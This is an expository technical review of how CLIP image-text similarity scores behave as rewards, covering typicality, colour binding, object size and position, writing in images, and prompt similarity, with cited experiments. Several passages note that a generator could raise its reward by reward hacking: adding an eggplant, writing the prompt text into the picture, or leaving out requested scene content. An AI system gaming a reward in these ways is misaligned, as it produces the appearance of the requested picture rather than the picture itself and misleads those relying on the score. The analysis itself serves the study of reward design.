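The last row uses the similarity score as a reward would, averaged over each member's pictures. If the 27 categories count as independent samples, the mean correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so it is probably above zero. But it is far too weak to predict how a penguin will score against a robin. CLIP's text encoder holds much more information about typicality than its image-text scores do.

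Vemuri and colleagues suggest that the low figure reflects a gap between the image and text representations, but this modality gap can't explain it alone. If all image vectors were displaced from the text vectors by the same amount, every picture's score for "a bird" would change about equally and the ranking would stay the same.

The human measure may have favoured the text comparison, because how many people name an animal in 30 seconds depends partly on how easily its name comes to mind, not only on how good an example it is. Removing the backgrounds also took away the settings in which typical and atypical members usually appear. Averaging over 20 pictures hides how much the results vary with the choice of picture, which matters for rewards because they usually score one picture at a time. In a pilot test with birds and VGG-19, an older image classifier, the correlation with people was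 0.242 when each bird had an average vector. With one random picture per bird, it ranged from −0.247 to 0.469 over 100 draws.

Other work adds little direct evidence. *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* tested networks that sort pictures into fixed classes and, unlike CLIP, have no text encoder. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) describes ratings that would suit a direct test of CLIP. In that study, 902 people saw pictures that shared a label and picked the most and least typical, for 1,500 labels with five pictures each. Correlating these ratings with CLIP's scores for the same pictures and labels would cover unusual poses and colours as well as unusual members. In May 2026, Durovic, Mur and colleagues wrote in *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations* that it was still unclear whether models like CLIP capture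 human behaviour as well as they match activity in the visual cortex.

### The purple lemon

Colour is easier to study than typicality because the right answer is obvious. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 pictures from photographs of 13 kinds of fruit and vegetable on white backgrounds, with two different kinds side by side in each picture. They completed the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ..." with each of red, yellow, purple, green and orange, and took the version with the highest CLIP score as the model's answer.

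CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time when the picture contained one object, but only 1.1% of the time when it contained two. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In 93.2% of the two-object cases, CLIP chose the colour of the other object (though a caption in the paper puts this at 80%). For example, it labelled a lemon "purple" and the eggplant next to it "yellow". Changing the arrangement or relative size of the objects made almost no difference.

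Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. They propose that CLIP treats a picture and a prompt as two bags of concepts, with no record of which colour belongs to which object. Lemons and yellow go together so often that the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture. The eggplant is still unaccounted for, and "purple" is the colour word that fits it best.

A toy calculation shows how this can follow from a cosine. Give each of the concepts lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple a vector of length one. Let lemon and yellow have a cosine of 0.5, and eggplant and purple likewise, while all other pairs are at right angles. Every picture and every prompt is the sum of its concepts, rescaled to length one. The cosines are then:

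| Picture | "a lemon" | "a yellow lemon" | "a purple lemon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow lemon | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Yellow lemon beside a purple eggplant | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Purple lemon | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

In the second row, "yellow" repeats part of what "lemon" already contributes, while "purple" adds a partial match with the eggplant, so the wrong prompt outscores the right one, as in the experiment. The first column shows what may happen to objects in an odd colour. Under the plain prompt "a lemon", the purple lemon scores lower than the yellow one because the prompt's vector leans towards yellow even though the word isn't in the prompt. CLIP's encoders are far more complicated than sums of four vectors, so the numbers only illustrate the proposed cause.

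If the proposed cause is right, the bias should disappear when the objects have colours nobody associates with them. Yamada and colleagues tested this with generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. CLIP recognised the colour of a single object about 80% of the time. With two objects, it chose the colour of the object it was asked about in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%. The toy calculation also gives a tie here, since "red" and "green" each match something in the picture and neither overlaps with "lemon". The vectors therefore encoded the unnatural colours but not which object had which colour.

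Colour may still contribute little to the overall distance between two pictures. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) compressed the distances between CLIP's image vectors for 360 photographs of rocks into eight dimensions. The resulting space matched human ratings of lightness and grain size well, but its correlation with ratings of red-green hue was only 0.09. The compression may have lost some of the colour information, since the correlation for hue with GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when they used ten dimensions instead of eight.

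Concept association bias also affects ordinary photographs and properties other than colour. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's errors on colour questions from a standard photograph question set, and attributed about half to the bias. Using 356 rendered scenes, they found the same pattern with parts of objects, such as a cat's tail or a car's wheel.

To compare models, they defined a score from the share of answers that name the asked object's property, $A$, and the share that name the other object's, $A^{*}$:

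$$\text{CAB} = \frac{A^{*}-A+1}{2}$$

A score of 0.5 means a model names the right object's property as often as the other object's, and 1 is the worst score. CLIP scored 0.961 on the fruit and vegetables. Nine versions with different image encoders all scored between 0.860 and 0.961, so a larger encoder did not help. OFA, a model that learned only by generating text, scored 0.111 and named the right colour 85.5% of the time. Models that combined contrastive training with text generation scored between CLIP and OFA.

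Tests with ordinary objects can easily mislead, as one attempted repair shows. Yamada and colleagues added a small network on top of CLIP's two frozen encoders to let picture and text information interact, and trained it to answer questions about photographs. Its score fell to 0.371, an apparent improvement. On unnaturally coloured pairs, however, it named the right colour only 21.6% of the time, half as often as the original CLIP, and mostly chose colours that were not in the picture. It had apparently learned which colours objects usually have, and it is less suitable than the original CLIP for rewarding unusual pictures such as one of a purple lemon.

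These experiments compare several prompts for one picture, so they don't directly measure how a model ranks several pictures for one prompt. In the toy calculation, a yellow lemon scores 0.61 for the prompt "a purple lemon", and adding an eggplant raises the score to 0.87. A true purple lemon still scores highest, but the calculation suggests that a system that struggles to draw one could increase its reward by adding an eggplant and leaving the lemon yellow, which would be reward hacking.

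### Odd scenes and advertisements

Some test collections go beyond colour to scenes that conflict with common sense. *Benchmarking VLMs' Reasoning About Persuasive Atypical Images* (Malakouti, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, WHOOPS!, as 500 synthetic scenes that put normal objects in unusual contexts, such as Einstein holding a smartphone. Another collection, ROME, alters basic properties such as colour and size.

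Testing whether an odd scene lowers CLIP's score requires an ordinary scene for comparison. For example, one could score images of a snowplough in snow and a similar snowplough in a desert against the caption "a snowplough". Asking CLIP to pick the desert image's caption from a list would not answer the question, because a shift that affects the image's scores with all captions equally does not change which caption scores highest.

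Malakouti and colleagues study deliberately unusual advertisements. A beer bottle may have the texture of feathers to suggest that the beer is light, or potato chips may replace flames to suggest that the chips are spicy. The images come from PittAds, a collection of 64,832 advertisements, 3,928 of which are annotated for how they depart from the ordinary. For each advertisement, a model must pick three correct statements of its message, which say what viewers should do and why.

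Researchers tested CLIP on a sample of 250 advertisements by having it pick the three correct statements for each one from a list. In the first test, the list also had 12 wrong statements taken from other advertisements, as in earlier research, and on average 92.2% of CLIP's choices were correct. In the second test, the wrong statements were 18 that GPT-4 wrote for each advertisement by changing the action, the reason, an adjective or an object in the correct ones. CLIP's average fell to 23.0%, compared with 14% for random choices.

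The drop came from changing the wrong statements. Both tests used the same pictures, so it does not show that atypical pictures confuse CLIP. When the wrong statements come from other advertisements, recognising the product is often enough to find the right one, but it does not help in choosing between "drink this beer because it is light" and "avoid this beer because it is light". CLIP did comparatively well when the wrong statement mentioned a different object and much worse when it changed the action or the reason. To show that atypicality itself does harm, one would have to compare CLIP on typical and atypical advertisements with equally difficult statements. The study makes a rough comparison of this kind only for LLaVA, a model that answers in words. At least one of LLaVA's choices was correct for 66.4% of advertisements without atypical elements and for 59.7% of the 250 in the sample.

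### Distance from the average picture

A geometric account of CLIP offers another way to define an unusual picture, without using people's ratings: by its low conformity, the average cosine that Levi and Gilboa introduced. With $u_j$ for the unit vector of picture $j$ and $N$ for the number of pictures, the conformity of picture $j$ is

$$C_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\neq j} u_j\cdot u_k$$

Computing this for every picture takes a very large number of comparisons, so they propose an estimate based on the average image vector $m$:

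$$\hat C_j = a\cos(u_j,m)+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. On the 5,000 validation pictures of MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, the estimate's correlation with the true value was 0.9998. Low-conformity pictures often showed distinctive people or objects, while high-conformity pictures showed scenes one could find anywhere.

The near-perfect correlation is largely a matter of algebra. Averaging a vector's dot products with many others gives the same result as taking its dot product with their average. With $\bar u$ for the average of the unit vectors and a large $N$, this means

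$$C_j \approx u_j\cdot\bar u = \lVert\bar u\rVert\cos(u_j,\bar u)$$

Levi and Gilboa average the vectors before rescaling them to length one, but since the lengths vary little, the direction is almost the same. The correlation therefore confirms that the shortcut works, not that pictures far from the average are unusual to people. (The paper gives $a$ as 1.461 for images. But $a$ should be about $\lVert\bar u\rVert$, which cannot exceed 1, so the published constants seem to come from the reverse fit. That would make $a$ about 0.68.)

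Whether a low-conformity picture also scores lower against a correct prompt depends on the prompt. Let $c$ be the cosine between the picture and the average picture, and $t$ the cosine between the prompt and the average picture. Remove the direction of the average from both vectors, and let $q$ be the cosine between what is left. The similarity score is then

$$s = c\,t+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{1-t^2}\;q$$

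Take $t=0.2$ and an ordinary photograph with $c=0.75$ and $q=0.20$. Its score is 0.28. An unusual photograph with $c=0.55$ loses 0.04 in the first term, but the second term now counts for more. The outcome depends on how well the distinctive part of the picture fits the prompt:

| Picture | Conformity, using 0.68 | $q$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Unusual, weaker specific match | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
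| Unusual, equal specific match | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Unusual, stronger specific match | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

These values are invented, but they show that distance from the average does not determine the score by itself. Levi and Gilboa's explanation of the geometry suggests that some unusual pictures will match their own captions very well. Common scenes cause many false negatives, since other captions in the batch also fit them. Placing such a scene near the average makes its cosines with different texts more alike, which limits the penalty. A picture that few other captions fit can lie further out, where its cosines with different texts vary more. By this reasoning, a photograph of a penguin could score highly for "a penguin on the ice" but poorly for "a bird". Levi and Gilboa's conformity measurements do not test this, because they compare pictures with pictures and texts with texts.

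### Likelihood in whitened CLIP

Conformity treats all directions in the vector space alike, although pictures vary a great deal in some and hardly at all in others. Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, correct for this by whitening, a transformation that gives every direction the same spread and removes the correlations between features. They compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of CLIP's image vectors over a reference set, choose a matrix $W$ with $W^{\top}W=\Sigma^{-1}$, and transform each picture's original vector $x$:

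$$y = W(x-\mu)$$

If the whitened features followed independent standard normal distributions, the log-likelihood of a picture would be

$$\ell(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d\log 2\pi+\lVert y\rVert^2\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The longer the whitened vector, the less likely the picture.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.01. Picture A differs from the mean by 0.10 in the first feature, and picture B by 0.03 in the second, so A is further from the mean in the original space. After whitening, A has a length of 1 and B a length of 3, so B's log-likelihood is lower by $(9-1)/2=4$. B is therefore about 55 times less likely under the model, because pictures vary so little in the second feature.

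Betser and colleagues tested this on a CLIP model with 768 features, with MS-COCO as the reference set. About 98% of the image features passed a test for normality. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026), later work by the same group on the type of loss CLIP uses, reports that features from contrastive training are almost exactly normal. But features that look normal one at a time need not be independent. If all 768 were independent and normal, the vectors would have an average length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The measured average was 27.4, but the standard deviation was 3.9. The group's theoretical standard deviation of 3.96 comes from putting the measured average into the formula. The length may still be useful for ranking pictures, but the probabilities calculated from it are unreliable.

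The rankings suggest that unusual style has a larger effect than difficult content. All the renditions in ImageNet-R had greater lengths than ordinary ImageNet photographs, with graffiti closest to the photographs and images from video games furthest away. The lengths for ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, were distributed almost as they were for ordinary ImageNet, but slightly higher. However, ImageNet-A is not a collection of unusual content such as blue bananas. A photograph can be hard to classify even when its content is typical, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

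A picture's likelihood also depends on the reference set. When Betser and colleagues took the reference photographs from Flickr8k instead of MS-COCO, the new likelihoods of the MS-COCO pictures correlated at 0.69 with the old ones.

A picture can also be close to the average without being likely. Levi and Gilboa found that pictures from the generator unCLIP had higher conformity than real photographs, while Betser and colleagues found that unCLIP's pictures were less likely than the photographs it started from. The two experiments used different CLIP models and gave the generator different inputs, but their results are compatible, because a generated picture can resemble the average scene in most respects and still contain small flaws in directions where real photographs hardly vary.

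Like conformity, this likelihood describes a picture without reference to a prompt. It estimates something like $P(x)$, which cancels out of the ideal similarity score. The main experiments in both papers show where CLIP places various pictures relative to the average. They don't show that atypical pictures score lower against a correct prompt.

### Frequency in the training data

Levi and Gilboa also link a picture's position to how often its subject appears in the training data. However, they did not count subjects in that data, but instead used conformity within MS-COCO to decide which pictures were common. Conformity is almost the same as closeness to the average, so finding common pictures near the average is not independent evidence about frequency.

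*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), the study that pruned CLIP's training set to see whether the model still recognised sketches, also compares test pictures with the training data more directly. For each test picture, the researchers found the most similar picture in LAION-400M, measured by the cosine between CLIP image vectors, and grouped the test pictures by that cosine in steps of 0.05. CLIP classified test pictures correctly more often when their nearest training picture was more similar, and the relationship was strong. Removing training pictures according to their similarity to the test pictures also changed accuracy considerably, which makes it less likely that the closely matched test pictures were simply easier.

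This suggests that CLIP will misname an atypical object, such as a blue banana, more often if its training data contains nothing similar. But similarity to the nearest training picture is a poor measure of frequency, since one close match counts as much as ten thousand. Accuracy doesn't indicate the raw score, either. Chickens would make a good test case because they are common but atypical birds. If frequency matters most for recognition, CLIP should reliably identify them as chickens. Their score for "a bird" could still be low if people who post pictures of chickens rarely use the word "bird".

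## Why the most conspicuous object dominates the score

A photograph of a chicken in a farmyard may also show a barn, a fence and a tractor, and CLIP encodes all of them in one vector. Large or central objects and legible writing affect that vector much more than small objects near the edge. In a crowded picture, the score for "a chicken" can therefore depend more on the chicken's size and position in the frame than on how well the picture shows it.

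### From patches to one vector

Besides the patches of the picture, a Vision Transformer processes one extra item, the class token, which belongs to no particular part of the picture. In each layer, the class token takes in a weighted average of what the patches contribute:

$$o = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the contribution of patch $i$ and $a_i$ is its attention weight. The weights add up to one. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the similarity score uses only the class token's final vector, not the patches' final vectors.

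A 224-by-224-pixel image divided into 32-pixel patches has 49 patches. A sofa that covers 20 of them contributes 20 terms to the sum, while a cup that fits into one contributes one. High attention to the cup could make up for this, but *CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari et al., 2025) found that in 8,000 rendered scenes, the class token gave more attention to the one large object than to the small ones. The paper reports the same bias toward large objects in Vision Transformers other than CLIP.

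The patches often hold the missing information. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) show a photograph in which the class token attends mainly to a table, while the patches also attend to a bottle and a wall socket. They conclude that the information is lost when the model pools the patches into one vector.

Some information about individual objects survives the pooling. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors identified the attributes of particular objects with about 0.9 accuracy in scenes with two objects and about 0.6 in scenes with many, still well above chance. But a classifier trained for one question can use information that barely affects the cosine similarity between the image and a text.

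### What captions leave out

Pooling explains why size matters, but training also affects what the vector retains. A picture contains far more than its caption mentions. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) calls this information imbalance. The image encoder has no access to the caption it has to match, so it lowers the loss most by emphasising what captions usually mention, which is the main object and perhaps one or two of its attributes.

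To test this, they defined a measure of object bias that compares pictures with pictures:

$$\text{MOAD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar s^{+}_{\text{obj}}-\bar s^{-}_{\text{obj}})-(\bar s^{+}_{\text{att}}-\bar s^{-}_{\text{att}})\right]$$

One measure of object bias compares how much a shared object and a shared attribute, such as colour, each raise the similarity between two pictures. Each effect is the average similarity of pictures that share the object or attribute minus that of pictures that don't, and the measure is the object effect minus the attribute effect. A positive value means that a shared object brings two pictures closer together than a shared attribute does. Most of the 98 contrastive models tested, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, had positive values, though models trained on more data had smaller ones.

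Schrodi and colleagues argue that objects dominate the score because a caption is more likely to name an object shown in the picture than an attribute shown in it. The caption of a photograph of a red car will nearly always include "car" but will often leave out "red". Overall word frequency does not explain the effect, since attribute words are more frequent than object words in LAION-2B.

They tested this by training small models on handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. For each model, a different factor always appeared in the captions, and the model became biased towards that factor. In a second experiment, the captions always named the digit and between one and five of its attributes. The more attributes they named, the smaller the object bias became. When the captions named everything, training also closed the modality gap, even if it had been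 large at the start. This counts against the view that random starting weights are the main cause of the gap.

Object bias here means a preference for objects over attributes, not for one object over another. But the same reasoning suggests that an encoder will give little weight to objects that captions usually omit. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) offers some support. Classifiers identified objects from the class token with perfect accuracy if the model's own caption mentioned them, and with 87% accuracy if it didn't. However, the model may have omitted objects because it had encoded them poorly.

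### Large objects and early words

To measure the preference for large objects in controlled scenes, Abbasi and colleagues rendered about 190,000 images in the 3D program Blender, each with two to five of 72 everyday objects. For scenes with one large and three small objects, they compared the scene's vector with the vectors of pictures of single objects and recorded which object matched best. They then ran a similar test on photographs from MS-COCO, using the objects' names instead of pictures, so this second test measures the similarity score itself. The table gives the share of matches that went to the largest of four objects, which would be 25% if there were no preference.

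| Model | Rendered scenes, matched with pictures | Photographs, matched with names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| SigLIP | 77.7% | 47.1% |

The shares for the four objects add up to 100%, so they don't show how often something absent from the picture matched best. Other explanations are also possible, because photographers tend to put the largest object in the centre and in focus.

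The text encoder also favours whatever the text names first. Abbasi and colleagues compared captions such as "pizza and apple and desk" with the names of single objects. With four objects in the caption, the first one matched best 50% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and 58% for SigLIP. Two models trained only on text slightly favoured the last object. A version of CLIP whose text encoder reads in both directions still favoured the first, so reading from left to right is not the cause.

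Abbasi and colleagues think the image encoder's preference for large objects carries over to the text encoder. In a sample of 200,000 image-text pairs from LAION, captions usually named the largest object early, so a text encoder that emphasises early words will match the image vectors better. The bias also grew as one model trained from 2 billion to 10 billion examples, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. Training a model on captions that list objects in random order would be a more direct test.

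The position of words matters in longer descriptions too. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open-source version), SigLIP and SigLIP 2 all became worse at matching detailed captions with the right pictures when copies of "This is a photo." came before the captions. The lengthened captions still fitted well within the length the models accept.

Together, the two biases can make a false caption beat a true one. Abbasi and colleagues had models choose between a correct caption and one that named an absent object. When the correct caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with the absent object, OpenAI's CLIP was right 99.6% of the time on rendered scenes. They then moved the largest object to the end of the correct caption and the absent object to the end of the wrong one. For a scene with a large toaster, the choice might be between "a car and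 a hat and a toaster" and "a toaster and a car and a truck". CLIP's accuracy fell to 52.2%, about the same as guessing, and SigLIP's fell from 99.5% to 72.4%. On COCO photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.4%, probably because the wrong captions now named the main object first.

A reward compares several pictures under the same prompt, so word order affects which missing objects lower the score most. For "a toaster and a car and a hat", leaving out the hat would probably lower the score less than leaving out the toaster.

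### Objects away from the centre

Chew and colleagues studied position using photographs of a household object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. They asked 17 models to choose between the object, the furniture, both, and something absent from the picture, and the correct answer was always "both". Objects on top of the furniture were usually near the centre of the picture, and the others were further out.

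All 17 models scored between 17.5 and 56 percentage points lower on the off-centre objects. The larger of OpenAI's two CLIP models fell from 94.2% to 76.7%, and SigLIP from 97.1% to 69.6%. In one example with a pot and a chair, moving the pot away from the centre made CLIP score "a chair" higher than "a pot and a chair", although the pot was still clearly visible.

An object under a table may also look smaller or be partly in shadow. To separate position from size, Chew and colleagues pasted small pictures of equal size onto textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a seven-by-seven grid or in the outer ring. Larger objects were easier to recognise, but objects in the outer ring were still harder to recognise than those in the centre.

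Some objects never reach the encoder, because OpenCLIP's standard preparation shrinks a picture until its shorter side fits the input size and then keeps only the central square. This removes 44% of the width of a 16:9 picture. Chew and colleagues checked that every object in their photographs was still visible after this step, and anyone who uses CLIP to grade wide scenes would have to do the same.

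### One object per picture

COCO photographs have labels for an average of 2.9 kinds of object, out of a possible 80. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP, given the names of all 80 kinds, detected only about one per picture. Airplanes, buses and giraffes were among the easiest to recognise, while the hardest included small things that usually accompany something else, such as computer mice, spoons and toothbrushes.

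The softmax probably accounts for part of this result. Suppose a picture contains three objects whose names have cosines of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25. With CLIP's scale of 100, the softmax turns these into shares of 84%, 11% and 4%, even before the other 77 names are included. Only one object appears to be present, although the cosines are close. In a reward based on the raw cosine, a high score for one name doesn't lower the others, so the count of one object per picture overstates the problem for rewards.

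However, raw cosines do fall in crowded pictures. Kang and colleagues averaged the cosines between each COCO photograph and the names of all the objects in it, and this average fell as the number of objects grew. With more than six to eight objects, the names were about as close to images of random noise as to the photographs of those objects. Objects in crowded photographs also tend to be smaller, so this measurement combines the effects of number and size.

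The method that Chen, Zhou and colleagues propose for detecting more objects has two stages, which they call cutting and sewing. In the cutting stage, CLIP scores 20 random crops of each picture as well as the whole. With $z_j$ for the confidence that object $j$ is present and $z_j^{(k)}$ for the confidence from crop $k$, the update is

$$z_j \leftarrow \max\left(z_j,\; z_j^{(k)}-0.1\right)$$

A small object takes up more of a crop than of the whole picture, and some crops exclude the dominant object. Subtracting 0.1 limits the effect of chance matches. Cutting COCO's training pictures into crops raised mean average precision from 64.9% to 70.6%. This metric measures how well the confidences rank pictures that contain an object above those that don't.

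In the sewing stage, they take the pictures that CLIP assigns most confidently to each class, paste small copies of them onto other pictures and combine the confidences. They use the results to train a small network on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder, after removing the encoder's pooling layer to keep local information. This network detects 3.4 kinds of object per picture, somewhat more than the labels list. Its mean average precision on COCO's test pictures is 72.5%, compared with 70.3% for an earlier method that also used no labels and 78.5% for a network trained on full labels. But it gives confidences only for a fixed list of classes, so it can't replace CLIP as a judge of arbitrary prompts.

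### Legible writing

Writing in an image can have an effect out of proportion to its size. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in CLIP that respond to both visual content and written words. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) recounts other researchers' finding that writing in a picture can dominate what CLIP recognises. A mug with the word "piano" on it might therefore score higher for "a piano" than for "a mug". Using writing to mislead a model this way is called a typographic attack.

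"Parrot captions" are captions that repeat the words in the picture. They fit the explanation by information imbalance. If a picture shows the word "sale" in large letters, its caption is likely to contain that word, so an encoder that can read will match the caption better. Image encoders can learn to read very well. CLIPPO, which has no separate text encoder and receives captions as pictures of text, performs about as well as CLIP.

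Larger encoders still respond to writing. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break down the class tokens of four CLIP models of different sizes. They estimated each component's contribution to a score from how the cosine would change without it. They found hundreds of components with unexpected meanings, including some that respond to lettering, and the larger models had similar problems. This shows that the encoders use writing, but not how often a written word changes which label scores highest.

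In Teterwak and colleagues' collections, pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.4 often contained the class name in writing, whereas an ordinary good match scores about 0.28. A system rewarded for a high score could therefore probably gain more by writing the prompt into its picture than by improving the drawing. This is why some projects that train programs to draw forbid text.

### A small cup beside a large sofa

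Suppose the prompt is "a cup" and the picture shows a correctly drawn cup on the floor, near the edge, with a large sofa in the middle. As a rough model, let the picture's vector be a weighted sum of a cup vector and a sofa vector at right angles to each other, rescaled to length one. With weights $a$ for the cup and $b$ for the sofa, the score is

$$s = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

| Picture | Weight of cup | Weight of sofa | Score for "a cup" |
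|---|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cup and sofa, equally prominent | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Small cup, large sofa | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Crop around the cup, with part of the sofa | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Sofa alone | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Real cosines cover a much narrower range, and the weights here are invented, but the order of the scores agrees with the evidence on size, position and crowding. The small cup should score lower than the same cup alone, and only somewhat higher than a picture without a cup. A clumsily drawn cup that fills the page could easily score higher than the small cup, because in this model it would need a match of only 0.33 with "a cup". None of the experiments measured how far the score drops as a single object shrinks beside an unrelated one, so the size of this effect in real scores is uncertain.

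Training on such a reward would push a system to enlarge the cup, move it to the centre and remove the sofa. This does no harm if the prompt asks only for a cup, but if the task needs a whole room, the system would be rewarded for leaving out most of it.

Cropping helps when the prompt names only the object and one knows roughly where it is. The object then covers more patches and sits in the centre, and if the original picture has enough pixels, the encoder also receives more detail. Searching for the object with many random crops is riskier because each crop is another chance for a false match. If the reward is the highest score among the crops, a system needs to fool CLIP on only one of them.

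A crop can also remove what the prompt describes. For "a cup beside a sofa", a close crop of the cup no longer shows where it stands. *ComCLIP* (2022) describes a method that divides a picture into parts for the subject, the object and the action, such as a woman, a skateboard and the act of carrying it. Using all three gave better matches than using any one alone.

Even when a prompt names a single object, the score may depend on the object's surroundings. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found that CLIP recognised a boat from the whole picture, not only from the boat itself. Context may matter even more in a simple drawing. A yellow disc above a row of hills is easy to recognise as the sun, but a crop that contains only the disc could show a coin or a ball.

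## Why distinct concepts are judged more reliably than close ones

A yellow disc could show the sun, a coin or a ball. How much their scores differ depends on the prompts as well as the picture, because if the text encoder gives two prompts similar embeddings, any image will get similar scores for both.

### The largest possible gap between two prompts

A picture's scores for two prompts can differ by at most the distance between the two text vectors, $\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $c$ is the cosine between them. This limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality (the size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths), since the picture's vector has length one. The limit depends only on the text vectors, so a better image encoder cannot raise it.

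Real gaps are far smaller. To reach the limit at $c=0.75$, a picture would have to score 0.35 for one prompt and −0.35 for the other, a much wider spread than CLIP produces for ordinary pictures. The exact gap is $k\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $k$ is the cosine between the picture's vector and the difference of the two text vectors. With an invented value of $k=0.05$ and CLIP's scale of 100, the results are:

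| Cosine between the prompts | Largest possible gap | Gap with $k=0.05$ | Softmax share of the better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.035 | 97% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.016 | 83% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 67% |

In practice $k$ will vary. A model trained on many captions that distinguish wolves from dogs may have learned image vectors that line up well with that difference.

The limit also matters for a reward, which uses only one prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a wolf", and a system draws a dog that scores 0.28 for "a dog". If the two prompts have a cosine of 0.99, the drawing's score for "a wolf" cannot fall below 0.14, and with the gap in the table it would be about 0.273. A drawing of a wolf that scores 0.28 for "a wolf" would be only 0.007 higher. Differences in style could easily outweigh that, since the scores for the invented photograph and ink drawing of a cat differed by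 0.04.

Text vectors lie close together even when their meanings are unrelated. Goodge and colleagues call this the text clustering effect. They measured the average cosine of 0.75 between class names and a broad list of labels. If the names pointed in unrelated directions, their cosines would be near zero and the largest possible gap would be 1.41, so clustering halves the limit. On a two-dimensional plot of CLIP's vectors, the names of ten classes, including "airplane" and "cat", were at almost the same spot, while the pictures formed clusters across the plot. BLIP, another image-text model, showed the same effect. Every text began with "This is a photo of a", which probably raised the cosines, so bare names may lie further apart.

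Clustering also allows large image offsets, which depend on how well an image matches the average text vector. That vector has a length of about $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$ if the texts have an average cosine of 0.75 with one another, but its length would be close to zero if they pointed in unrelated directions.

### Similar captions, frequent words and concrete words

In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) tested one of OpenAI's original CLIP models on SVO-Probes, a collection of over 48,000 pairs of images and sentences. Each sentence has a subject, a verb and an object. It comes with a matching picture and a picture in which one of the three is different, such as dogs sitting on grass instead of a girl. For each sentence, they computed the score of each picture and the gap between the two.

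The mismatched picture scored higher when its own caption was more similar to the one being tested. The limit on the gap would lead us to expect this, but similar captions also tend to describe pictures that look alike, so the study cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the image. CLIP scored the matching picture higher 88.8% of the time when the object differed, 86.9% when the subject differed and 81.5% when the verb differed.

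Frequent words raised the scores of matching and mismatched pictures by about the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed. Word frequency therefore acts mostly through the prompt offset, so it can distort comparisons of average scores between two sets of captions.

Concrete words such as "table" also raised both scores compared with abstract words such as "beauty", but they raised the mismatched picture's score more, so the gap narrowed. Words for food had the same effect, adding 0.042 to the matching score and 0.050 to the mismatched one. These correlations come from testing many word properties, each at the 5% significance level, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance.

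The gap between the matching and mismatched pictures' scores was wider when the words shared by both pictures had more dictionary senses, because the mismatched picture scored lower. This seems to contradict what one would expect of ambiguous words. But the mismatched pictures in SVO-Probes differ from the caption in a subject, verb or object and don't systematically show a word's other meaning, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when a picture does.

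### Cranes and Egyptian cats

When a polysemous word such as "crane" names both a bird and a machine, the two concepts have the same prompt. The distance between their text vectors is therefore zero, and every picture gets the same score for both. Compound nouns cause a related problem because their meaning is not the sum of their parts. A guinea pig is not a pig, but if the text vector for "guinea pig" partly reflects the word "pig", pictures of pigs will score too high for it.

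Dreyer and colleagues searched for such cases using the components into which they had divided CLIP's image vectors. Using a fifth of ImageNet's training pictures, they measured how much each component usually contributes to the score when a picture is compared with its own class name. They then looked at high-scoring pictures from other classes, flagged components that contributed more than three standard deviations above their usual level, and inspected the results by hand. They found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds: ambiguous words, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the picture, and spurious correlations, where CLIP relies on something that merely tends to accompany the object.

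For each case, they measured how well the score separates pictures of the class from the misleading ones using the AUC, the probability that a random picture of the class scores higher than a random misleading one. This compares pictures under the same prompt, as a reward does. The table shows how much the AUC changed when they put the name into templates such as "an image of a ..." or used ImageNet's full class name, which often lists alternative names, as in "goldfish, Carassius auratus".

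| Kind of failure | Cases | Templates | Full class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
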